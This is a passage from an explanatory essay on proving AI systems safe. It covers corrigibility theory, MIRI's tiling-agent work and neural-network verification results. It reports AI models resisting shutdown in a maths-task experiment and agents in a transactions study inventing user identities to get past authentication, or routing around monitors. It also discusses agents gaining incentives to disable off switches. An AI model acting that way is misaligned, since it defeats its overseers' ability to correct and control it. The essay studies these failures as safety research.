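One line of work makes the agent unsure of its own goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the "off-switch game" of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which the agent treats the human as a source of information. Suppose the agent thinks a plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, and so is switching itself off. Letting a human who knows the answer decide is worth 5 on average, so the agent keeps the off switch working. This incentive disappears if the agent becomes certain of its goal. It also disappears if the agent can get the same information elsewhere, and the agent may then prefer to disable the switch, find out for itself and then decide. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming error in the agent's model of what people want can also remove the incentive, even though such errors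 are the main reason for wanting an off switch.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proved that no single reward function can meet all five conditions in every environment that contains an off switch, a way for the agent to tamper with its reward, and catastrophes that the reward function wrongly scores as good. He instead gave his agent five separate scores, for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes, and doing the task. The weights on these scores are so far apart that no success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. He proved that in a single round this agent's best strategy is always to wait for the human's decision. For many rounds, with self-copying agents and imperfectly learned scores, he proved an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

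The guarantee depends on the five definitions. The truthfulness score, for example, is positive if every sentence the agent utters is true. But an agent can mislead people by saying some true things and leaving out others, and Soares and colleagues warned in 2015 that penalties for deception give an agent an incentive to look for methods that the definition of deception misses. Nayebi also proved that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good. To show that his own agent benefits people on average, he had to assume that its overseer switches it off whenever the available evidence favours doing so, and that switching it off is not itself harmful on average. He describes the remaining problem as the ordinary machine-learning one of learning the scores accurately. But somebody still has to decide what the scores should be in cases that nobody has met before, so part of the problem of definition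 remains in the training data.

Another proposal reverses the condition against seeking shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggested building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, so that an AI that acquired dangerous abilities would act as a tripwire by shutting itself down. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) sketches a proof for a setup in which developers put the AI in a weak inner box inside a strong outer one, and an AI able to escape the inner box can press its own shutdown button. The informal theorem is that developers will never create an AI with dangerous abilities. It assumes that they anticipated every dangerous ability when they designed the inner box, that abilities never jump suddenly, that the AI really does pursue shutdown, and that people don't simply carry on after an AI has shut itself down. The first assumption brings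 back much of the original problem, because every dangerous ability is itself hard to specify.

### Are the definitions converging?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares the 2015 conditions with those that the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed in 2024, and adds a version for the case that matters most for existential risk. With Nayebi's restatement, that makes four lists:

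| The agent should | Soares and colleagues | Thornley | Nayebi | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down when asked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Where its actions would lead to existential catastrophe |
| Not prevent the request | Yes | Yes | Yes | In the same circumstances |
| Not cause the request | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Build only agents that also obey | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
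| Otherwise pursue its goals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The core requirements have hardly changed in eleven years, which shows some convergence, but the lists differ on when the agent should obey and whether it may ask to be shut down. Thorstad sees nothing wrong with an agent that encourages people to switch it off when it is about to cause a catastrophe. The mathematics has converged much less, since compensating rewards, uncertainty about goals, ranked scores and a desire for shutdown are very different constructions.

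Thornley also proved a theorem about why the conditions are hard to meet together. Under six assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent people from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. The theorem does not apply to an agent that is averse to tampering, as Thorstad notes, though its designer would have to define tampering.

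Even "when asked" needs a careful definition. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. A plain instruction to comply cut this to 2 per cent or less for the two OpenAI models, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped avoiding shutdown if the instructions also explained that complying meant continuing to ask for problems, so some of the apparent resistance was probably confusion about the request. The experiment used 2025 models and a harmless task, so it is weak evidence about what a powerful AI would do.

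### Does vagueness put a limit on specification?

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argued that no specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as "harm" can ever be complete, however much data goes into it. Let O be the truth about whether something is harmful and I the AI's specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about O before learning anything. It is 1 bit for a fair coin. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that if H(O) is above zero, then

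I(O; I) < H(O)

so some uncertainty about harm always remains. Young derives it from the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing data cannot add information about its source, and from the fact that O is external to the specification.

The data processing inequality alone gives only "less than or equal to". For example, a fair coin is external to a camera, but a camera that records every toss correctly captures all the information in each toss. A strict "less than" requires "external" to mean that the specification lacks some of the information, which is what the theorem was supposed to prove.

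A sounder version needs a premise about harm itself. Suppose that people who know all the facts would still sometimes disagree about whether an action is harmful, and that no further fact would settle it. Then no rule based on the facts can match the truth every time. If half of all cases are harmful and one case in five is an even toss-up of this kind, the best possible rule captures 0.8 of the 1 bit of information about whether a case is harmful. Harm may well work this way in medicine or ethics. Young suggests measuring this indeterminacy by studying how often people disagree about cases such as which patients to treat first.

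Even so, an incomplete specification is not always unsafe. A rule that forbids everything harmful, along with every case that could go either way, loses information but lets no harm through. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that the danger of an omission depends on the task, the environment and the actions available. The rule about emailing customer records would have been enough for an agent that could send things out only by email. Conversely, an unsafe specification can score highly on Young's proposed measure of alignment, the ratio I(O; I)/H(O), since one that scored 99 per cent could miss only the case in which everybody dies.

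*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) derives the minimum information about people's real objective that a designer must put into a capable AI's objective for the AI to do well by the real one. This minimum can be prohibitively large. One version of the result assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible gives the designer no information about any other. Human values are more regular, so someone who knows that poisoning one city is bad can infer a good deal about poisoning others. The true minimum may therefore be far lower, though nobody knows how low.

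### How AI agents fare with specifications today

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safe plans for agents built on large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. They concluded that specification is the bottleneck.

In one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o translated plain-language descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. Its translations were well formed 96.1 per cent of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8 per cent of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2 per cent of the time. A checker accepts any well-formed formula, even one with the wrong meaning. If "log in before reading any data" is translated as "log in at some point", the checker will approve a plan that reads the data first.

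GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the AI systems that found 80 faulty specifications in CLEVER are surely better at this kind of work. The exact percentages matter less than how the researchers got them. They could check whether a formula had the right meaning only because the benchmark's makers had already written a correct formula for every problem, and nobody has done that for a new safety specification.

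Blocking unsafe steps also doesn't ensure that a task gets done safely. In a study of agents that carry out transactions under written rules, monitors blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user identities to get past authentication checks, and others found another unsafe route when a monitor blocked the first, much like the agent with the customer records.

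That is a single study, and another system in the survey did much better. Agent-C intervenes while the model is still writing its next action and steers it towards one the rules allow. With GPT-5, it raised compliance with the rules from 83.7 to 100 per cent and task success from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. But the 100 per cent measures compliance with rules somebody had already written for a closed domain. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main conclusions the lowest grade of certainty, and when they repeated their search they found ten relevant studies they had missed.

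### Would the right concept make the proof easy?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth accepted that people lack a definition but was more hopeful. He argued in an online exchange that once somebody had solved the conceptual problems, proofs about a friendly AI would be easy, meaning that a team of experts could reliably produce them in a year or two.

Wentworth's example was sorting. A list is in order if each item is no larger than the next, which reduces a fact about the whole list to comparisons between neighbours. A programmer can use this idea to write a sorting program, then prove that it always works by following its steps instead of checking every possible list. Wentworth expected "aligned" to work similarly. He thought people were missing some basic insight into what the word means, and that once they had it, they could build an AI that meets the definition by construction.

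Cryptography offers some support for Wentworth's claim that proofs take little work once the concept is defined. The two-message game defined "the attacker learns nothing" precisely enough to use in proofs, and many proofs followed. But the seL4 team had a clear idea of what a kernel should do and still needed 20 person-years for the proof, so Wentworth probably underestimated the work at the time. His claim looks stronger now that AI agents can do most of that work.

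Wentworth's critic doubted that the concept exists. The critic argued that people can test for "deception" and "wanting" because both have clear cases, but both also have unclear ones, and a proof needs an exact boundary. The critic also said that engineers trust cars and rockets largely because of crash tests and wind tunnels. Wentworth answered that engineers start by understanding what they build and use tests to catch what they have missed. For example, they can make a beam twice as strong as necessary, whereas nobody knows which number to double to make an AI safer. He valued proofs mainly as evidence that people understand the system.

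Corrigibility is the best available test of his hope. Eleven years of work on it have produced several partial concepts but no agreed one, though that is not long enough to show that none exists. A harder question is how anyone would recognise the right concept. Trying a few lists will usually expose a wrong definition of "sorted", but a wrong definition of "aligned" may look right in every case that people can safely try.

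### Narrow specifications

Perhaps people need to define only a few outcomes that must not happen. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) derives limits on the probability of harm, where harm can be any event that either happens or doesn't. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) also lets designers choose the harmful event. It argues that their choice need not be perfect because it affects only the analysis of the system and the guardrail, a filter around a separately trained AI. Designers who found a gap in their definition could presumably change the filter without retraining the AI.

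If the chosen event is too broad, the guardrail blocks harmless actions. If it is too narrow, the theorem is still true but people have no protection against the harms it leaves out. Designers can choose to err towards breadth. Instead of listing forbidden ways to leak customer records, the company could let the agent send only messages from approved templates, filled in with approved kinds of information. A proof of that rule would cover the web page, the shared folder and routes nobody had thought of, because the rule forbids everything it doesn't explicitly allow. Similarly, a program that can send a MySQL server only three requests, all tested by the server's operators, avoids most of the MySQL problem.

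Such rules are easy to define, as the encryption game is, because everything passes through a channel that people have described completely, and a simple program can decide whether each item is allowed. Rules become difficult to define when they refer to an agent's incentives, as corrigibility does, or to its effects on a world that nobody has modelled. The easily defined rules also make a system less useful. A company can list in advance the emails it is willing to send, but nobody can list the new drugs and chip designs that people would want from an AGI.

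## How far did attempts to prove things about self-improving AI get?

Proving that an AI keeps its goals when it rewrites itself looks easier than proving that it is friendly, because it doesn't require a definition of what is good for people. Researchers at MIRI worked on such proofs for more than a decade. They found exactly why the simplest approach fails and proved that some idealised agents avoid the failure, but none of those agents is much like a real AI.

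### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can change any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is useful. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, which can be a poor one, and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, here its expected total reward over the rest of its life. The searcher goes through candidate rewrites until it proves that making one now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. The program then makes that rewrite, which may replace the searcher too.

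Schmidhuber proved that any rewrite the machine has shown to be better than leaving its code alone is the best one available, given the axioms and the machine's resources. If the machine leaves its code alone, its searcher keeps running and may find a better rewrite later, so the value of leaving the code alone includes that possibility. A proof that rewriting now is better therefore also shows that waiting for another rewrite is not worthwhile.

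The Gödel machine must skip any improvement it cannot prove useful, whether because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too much time or memory. Schmidhuber thought this was not a concern, since people could not do much without a proof either. That is doubtful, because engineers often adopt changes that they have tested but not proved useful. The theorem also does not ensure that the utility function is a good one.

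Yudkowsky wanted similar proofs for the sake of safety. In a December 2008 post that MIRI quotes, he wrote that the only way he saw to create a Friendly AI was for programmers with a deep understanding of intelligence to build a mind whose changes to itself were "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic". A proof that a rewrite is not catastrophic establishes less than Schmidhuber's theorem, because it doesn't have to show that the rewrite is the best one.

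### Why an agent cannot vouch for its successor

An AI that designs a more capable successor cannot predict everything the successor will do, because if it could, it would already be as capable. MIRI's researchers called this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* (2016) gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched for moves, so they had good reason to believe it would try to win. Likewise, a proof about a successor has to be about how the successor chooses its actions.

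Suppose that an AI called A controls the floodgates of a dam. It takes an action only after proving that the action is safe, meaning that the water will stay below the top of the dam. Its proofs use a system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. A has designed a faster version of itself, B, with the same rule and the same T, and has to decide whether to hand over the gates. By reading B's code, A can prove this:

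*If B takes an action, then T contains a proof that the action is safe.*

But A's own rule requires something stronger:

*If B takes an action, then the action is safe.*

To get from the first statement to the second, A must prove, for every action open to B, that if T contains a proof that the action is safe, then the action is safe. This looks like a formality, since A relies on T's proofs itself. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes it impossible. Write □φ for "T contains a proof of φ". Löb's theorem is:

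*If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.*

So T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements that it proves anyway. For example, φ could be the false statement that closing every gate during a flood is safe. If A could prove that implication for φ, T would also prove φ, and A's rule would allow it to close the gates, flooding the valley.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and means "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Logicians can construct such sentences by a method of Kurt Gödel's. *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* gives the steps, which come to this:

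1. If T proves L, then T also proves □L, because T can reproduce the check of its own proof. L and □L together give φ. T can carry out this reasoning about itself, so T proves □L → □φ.
2. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Together with step 1, this means that T proves □L → φ.
3. But □L → φ is exactly what L means. So T proves L, and therefore also □L.
4. From □L and step 2, T proves φ.

A therefore has to reject B, although B is just as careful as A. A could approve a successor that used a weaker system. Let T+1 be T with extra axioms which imply that everything T proves is true, and let T+2 extend T+1 in the same way. Suppose A uses T+2, B uses T+1 and a third version, C, uses T. A can approve B because A's axioms imply that everything B proves is true, and B can approve C for the same reason. C's axioms don't imply that everything T proves is true, so C cannot approve another version that uses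 T.

The designers could start the AI at T+1,000,000, but after a million rewrites it would be back at T. Starting at an infinite level does not help, because each successor needs a lower level than the last, and any such descent reaches the bottom after finitely many steps. The AI would also get worse at mathematics with each rewrite. For example, if T is ordinary arithmetic, T+1 can prove that every strategy for chopping the heads off a hydra that keeps growing new ones eventually kills it, however tall it is. T can prove this for any particular height, but not for all heights at once.

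One reader of the walkthrough proposed a simple solution, in which A checks only that B and every later version keep the rule of acting on proofs in T. People who trust T would then have good reason to trust every version. This works as long as nothing alters T or the proof checker, and it resembles what developers do when they run a proof checker on a machine that the AI cannot alter. The reader noted that the AI could then never improve its logic. It would also be following a rule that it could not justify by its own standard, which matters if it can rewrite the rule.

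### Tiling agents

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff released a draft paper on agents that approve successors very similar to themselves. They called such agents "tiling" because the design repeats like tiles. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they refined the work at two MIRI workshops, one of them with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano.

Some repairs that look reasonable would let A take unsafe actions. Suppose that A's rule accepts an action if the action is safe, or if T proves that the action meets this very rule. The second clause can be met without any proof of safety. For any action, T can prove that if T proves the action meets the rule, then the action meets the rule. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every action meets the rule, including closing the gates in a flood.

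Two of the constructions work. The first uses an infinite series of systems, T0, T1, T2 and so on. Tn contains the axiom that if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard theory of sets, then whatever Tn+1 proves is true. A computer can check this condition for any particular n, so an agent using Tn can approve a successor that uses Tn+1. T0 cannot prove that the condition holds for every n, and this keeps the system consistent. All the systems are equally strong, so the AI loses no logical strength from one generation to the next. But T0 also proves that some number does encode a contradiction in ZF, which is false as far as anyone knows.

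The second construction adds a number k to the language of T without fixing its value. If k is above zero, then replacing k with k−1 in any statement the system proves gives a true statement. When a successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, its predecessor can conclude that the action is safe for k−1 steps. People outside the system know that k can be as large as they like, so they can be confident about any number of generations. But the agent cannot even prove that k is above zero, and the walkthrough's author could not tell what k would mean to it.

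Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thus showed that Löb's theorem does not rule out every self-approving design. Their result covers agents that never act on probabilities and already have an exact logical statement of their goal. The obstacle from Löb's theorem does not depend on having unlimited time to search for proofs. Andrew Critch proved a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited resources, in a paper that MIRI announced in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020).

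### From proofs to probabilities

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares reviewed this work in a January 2015 report. In its abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they concede that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defend proof as the best available model of abstract reasoning about a successor. The usual theory of rational choice, in which an agent compares the expected results of its options, does not reflect the Vingean principle.

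An agent that used probabilities would also need to assign them to mathematical claims it had not yet settled. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this, because it requires anyone who is certain of the axioms to be certain of everything that follows from them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues removed this difficulty in *Logical Induction* (2016) by treating probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the reasoner's probability for that statement. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits at those prices while risking only a limited sum. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets this condition and proved that any reasoner meeting it has many good properties.

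Some of these properties are a probabilistic form of the trust that Löb's theorem forbids. A logical inductor's probability for a statement comes to equal the probability it expects to assign later. It also treats its future confidence in a statement as evidence that the statement is true. Assuming that it will later assign the statement more than 70 per cent, its current estimate is also, roughly, above 70 per cent.

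Self-reference causes no contradiction here because the probabilities can settle at the threshold a sentence refers to. The sentence "on day n the reasoner will give this sentence a probability below 80 per cent" is false if the reasoner gives it 90 per cent and true if the reasoner gives it 10 per cent. A logical inductor's probability for it converges on 80 per cent, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 per cent it will fall on. For the same reason, the self-trust property has to leave a small margin. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same theory, describes this as giving the reasoner only limited-precision access to its future beliefs.

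Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses its resources badly, and the theorems describe what happens eventually, with poor bounds on how soon, so they give no assurance about an AI that rewrites itself early on. The algorithm also does not choose actions. The "future self" in these theorems is the same algorithm after more computation, whereas a self-improving AI would have to trust a different algorithm.

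### An agent with no reason to change itself

The most recent of these results extends the work from beliefs to decisions. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. They studied agents that follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent responds to a situation the way it would have wanted to commit to responding before it knew the situation would arise.

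In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole plan of action at the start. The theorem for this version needs one assumption, fairness, which means that results depend only on the agent's outward behavior. A plan in which the agent rewrites itself then has the same value as one in which it behaves identically without the rewrite, so rewriting is never strictly better. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because an agent that has planned everything in advance never has to trust a later self whose choices it cannot foresee.

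A second version chooses one response at a time, which is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate its choices. Suppose someone asks the agent twice to press a red or a green button and wipes its memory in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it believes its other choice will probably be red, it presses red, and it would do better to turn itself into an agent that plans both choices together. Demski and colleagues needed five assumptions to prove that this version has no reason to rewrite itself. Some of them rule out such coordination failures, and another allows each rewrite to change only one response.

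The assumption that worried them most requires the agent to know how good its later choice will be without knowing what the choice is. They compared this to knowing the quality of your next chess move before you have found the move. The fairness condition is also more restrictive than it sounds. If developers inspected an AI's code and switched the AI off when they found a change, actually rewriting the code would have different results from pretending to, and the theorem would not apply. Even where the theorem holds, the agent may be indifferent between rewriting itself and leaving itself alone, so it might still rewrite itself.

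Demski and colleagues call their proofs mathematical sketches and say that such theorems have "a long way to go" before they offer significant practical advice.

### Why MIRI changed its strategy

MIRI had begun to shift its main effort elsewhere in 2017. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) explained that the earlier theory had been meant to achieve "deconfusion", the ability to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense, and never to produce a blueprint for a safe AGI. The new research had the same purpose but involved building software to test ideas, so MIRI could use good engineers as well as the unusual kind of mathematician it had relied on. Soares thought speed was essential because machine learning was advancing quickly. MIRI would also no longer publish its results by default.

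Soares mentioned in passing that he had solved the original tiling problem and that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". MIRI's fundraising post that year listed the paper as forthcoming. In 2025, Demski and colleagues did not cite the paper and still described Löb's theorem as a significant obstacle for agents that reason by proof.

In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020), MIRI reported "limited progress" on its new directions. A MIRI summary quoted Soares's verdict that they had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as the main effort. He was referring to the engineering work. The older mathematical work continued, although MIRI later said it had not tried to enlarge the team in 2021 and 2022.

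In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI announced a larger change, making public communication and policy its top priority. It had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Some of its staff had not expected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to be so impressive, or the public to take the risk so seriously. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers gave dates for AGI, and the median was nine years away, far sooner than in the forecasts MIRI had collected around the time of Dai's remark.

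### Difficulty, or too few people?

This record gives some support to Dai's fourth premise. The researchers who most wanted proofs about self-improving AI worked on them for over ten years before their own institute concluded that there would not be enough time. But a slow start by a tiny group is weak evidence about how long a large field would need. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy post guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the alignment problem, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter also noted that physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein found better concepts, so a long period without progress can end suddenly.

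More people could not have removed the obstacle, because Löb's theorem is proved, but they could have looked for more kinds of agent that avoid it. The proofs are short, and the longest one in the main text of *Understanding Trust* takes about a page. The hard part was finding assumptions that were both believable and strong enough to give a result, and *Understanding Trust* acknowledges that it does not succeed in this. AI systems that write millions of lines of proof do not remove that difficulty, though they might help by testing many more sets of assumptions than 20 people could.

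The case for continuing theoretical work does not depend on direct proofs about a finished AGI. In an online exchange, a defender of this work described a pipeline that starts with theoretical models and moves to models that combine theory with experiment. Engineers would then build systems while tracking every difference between the models and reality, and would test them in many ways, including formal verification. The critic agreed that people need to be able to state theorems about AGI, but thought that proofs about simplified systems could not give reliable guarantees about large models with complex behaviour. The defender replied that designers could choose architectures that make proofs easier, and that some properties hold for whole classes of architecture.

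Vanessa Kosoy's research is an example of work at the start of such a pipeline. MIRI named infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, among the most interesting research it had published in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian agent has a list of hypotheses that each assign a probability to everything that might happen, and the real world is too complicated for any of them to be right. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open, and the agent picks the action whose worst case is best. A real AI's situation is closer to this than to that of a system that proves everything from complete axioms, but infra-Bayesianism is still a theory of idealised learners.

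All these results differ most from practice in their assumptions about how people build AI. A and B can each read the other's rule for choosing actions. Developers make today's systems by gradient descent, which adjusts billions of numbers little by little to improve the system's behaviour, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. In 2018 Soares expected an AGI built this way to be too opaque to align, and MIRI tried in some of its unpublished work to replace gradient descent with something more transparent. To apply a theorem about trust to a trained system, somebody would first have to show that the system meets the theorem's assumptions, for example that it chooses by one fixed rule and has an accurate description of that rule.

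## What can be proved about a trained neural network?

Training produces an exact description of the system, though not a written rule for choosing actions. The description is a list of weights, the numbers that gradient descent adjusts. A network multiplies its input by some of the weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to each sum, and repeats this in each layer. Anyone who has the weights can therefore try to prove theorems about the network, and since 2017 researchers have built tools that do this automatically.

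### What a verifier proves

The tools try to prove that every input in a certain set produces an output with a certain property. For example, if a network labels a photo correctly, a verifier might try to prove that the label stays the same when each colour value in the photo changes by at most one step out of 255. Even a tiny photo of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and each can go down a step, stay the same or go up a step. That makes up to 3^3,072 nearby photos, a number with more than 1,400 digits, so nobody can test them all.

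The mathematics is easiest to see in a network with two units. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into 0. Take

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

The crudest method bounds each part separately. ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1, and so is ReLU(−x), so y is between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but loose, because the two parts can't both be positive. The real range of y is 0 to 1, but a verifier using this method could not prove that y stays below 1.5.

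Splitting on the sign of x gives the exact answer. If x is positive or zero, the second part is 0 and y = x, which is between 0 and 1. If x is negative, the first part is 0 and y = −x, which is also between 0 and 1. But a network with n such units, each with its own input, has 2^n combinations of signs, which is more than a billion for 30 units.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that leading verifiers first try a method that takes less computation. They enclose each ReLU between straight lines and keep track of how the lines depend on x. In the example, ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1 for every x, so the verifier can prove that y is at most 1 without splitting anything.

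The lines are not always exact. On the same range, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5) is never above 0, but the best lines of this kind only prove an upper bound of 0.25. Such errors can grow quickly with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used the crude method for some of the layers in networks of width 256, the error in the final bounds rose from a few units with four layers to about 750 with six. If the lines are too loose to settle a question, the verifier splits the problem by the sign of one unit's input, recomputes the lines for both cases, and continues until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

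### How hard the problem is

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case. A fast method for one such problem would give fast methods for all of them.

Katz and colleagues showed how to turn a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a question about a network. The puzzle is to decide whether a list of conditions, each similar to "a or b or not c", can all be true at once. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a unit that computes ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds. Other units can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether some input makes every condition's unit output 0 would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

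The theorem is about the hardest cases and does not imply that a typical network is hard to verify. Even networks built from 3-SAT puzzles can be manageable. In the 2026 verification competition, four tools solved all problems in a set of 100 such networks, with up to 100 variables each. The theorem also applies only to verifiers that must always reach an answer. A verifier that may return "unknown" can be fast.

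Young considered another task, checking whether the ambiguous terms in a statement have a consistent interpretation, and proved that a simplified version is also NP-complete. Young concluded that an AI cannot reliably and exhaustively check its own compliance with complex instructions. That conclusion is too strong, because the hardest cases may again be rare or avoidable.

Still, the hardness of verification limits what AI-written proofs can do here. A counterexample is always short because it is a single input, but a proof that none exists may have to be enormous. Most complexity theorists expect that some true claims of this kind have no short proof, so even a perfect search would not find one.

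### Results from the 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers in a yearly competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from July 2026. Each of the 13 tools ran on one rented computer, usually with a single graphics processor, and had a time limit for each problem. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 93.8 per cent, by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote Vibecheck in two months for two researchers at Stony Brook University.

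The winner's results varied a lot between types of network:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Problems | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The advice to the pilot is acceptable throughout a range of flight situations | 186 | 100% |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | A system that starts in a safe state stays safe | 12 | 100% |
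| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Small changes to an image don't change its label | 18 | 100% |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same | 200 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same | 200 | 61.5% |

Progress on ACAS Xu has been fast. The first attempts to check these networks took between seconds and days per problem, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

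The vision transformers are the most relevant to current AI, because large language models are also transformers. They had only two or three layers, and pixel values could change by at most one step out of 255. Even so, the winner solved fewer of these problems than it did for networks thousands of times as large. Transformers are harder to verify partly because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and straight lines approximate these products less well than they approximate a ReLU.

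Another tool, ACT, reported that it had proved all 200 properties of the transformers. This result is hard to assess because the designers of this set had removed the problems for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warned that the remaining problems might not reveal whether a verifier gives wrong answers. The organisers marked ten of ACT's answers to other problems as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. They marked 94 such answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner.

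These errors matter because a verifier's positive result is less trustworthy than a proof in Lean. People who rely on a verifier usually have to trust the whole program, not just a small kernel as in Lean. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to output proofs that another program can check.

#### From the competition to language models

The largest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are far bigger than any in the competition. A model with a trillion parameters would be about 7,000 times the size of VGG-16 and 13 million times the size of the larger vision transformer. Memory is one obstacle, because a standard verifier keeps the weights, and matrices of similar size, on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks by spreading the weights over two processors. Their method leaves the bounds just as loose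 and does not reduce the number of cases.

The properties being proved are a bigger problem. A proof that small changes to an input do not affect its label assumes that the original label was right, and it covers only inputs close to that one. For a language model, the equivalent would be a proof that it responds in the same way to slight variations of one prompt. That would not show that the response was safe, and it would not cover other prompts.

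The competition's language task illustrates the difficulty. It used two classifiers of about 4,000 parameters, one to recognise when somebody asks whether they are talking to a robot and one to recognise medical questions. A much larger, unverified network had already turned each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers generated paraphrases of a sentence, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and required the classifier to give the same answer everywhere in the box. The winner settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 662.

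Neither result applies directly to real sentences, because a counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to anything a person could write, and a new paraphrase may lie outside the box. The specification gap therefore exists even in a network with one hidden layer.

The safety certificates are closer to what people want from a safety proof, because they cover every state in a region and concern what the whole system does. The tools verify a network that includes a model of the system's physics, so the proof depends on that model being right. These systems have two to six state variables.

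### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most verifiers prove things about an ideal network that calculates with real numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, the next number after 16,777,216 (2^24) is 16,777,218, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged. A computer using this format gets 0 if it works out 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right, but 1 if it subtracts first and then adds 1. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so their results can vary.

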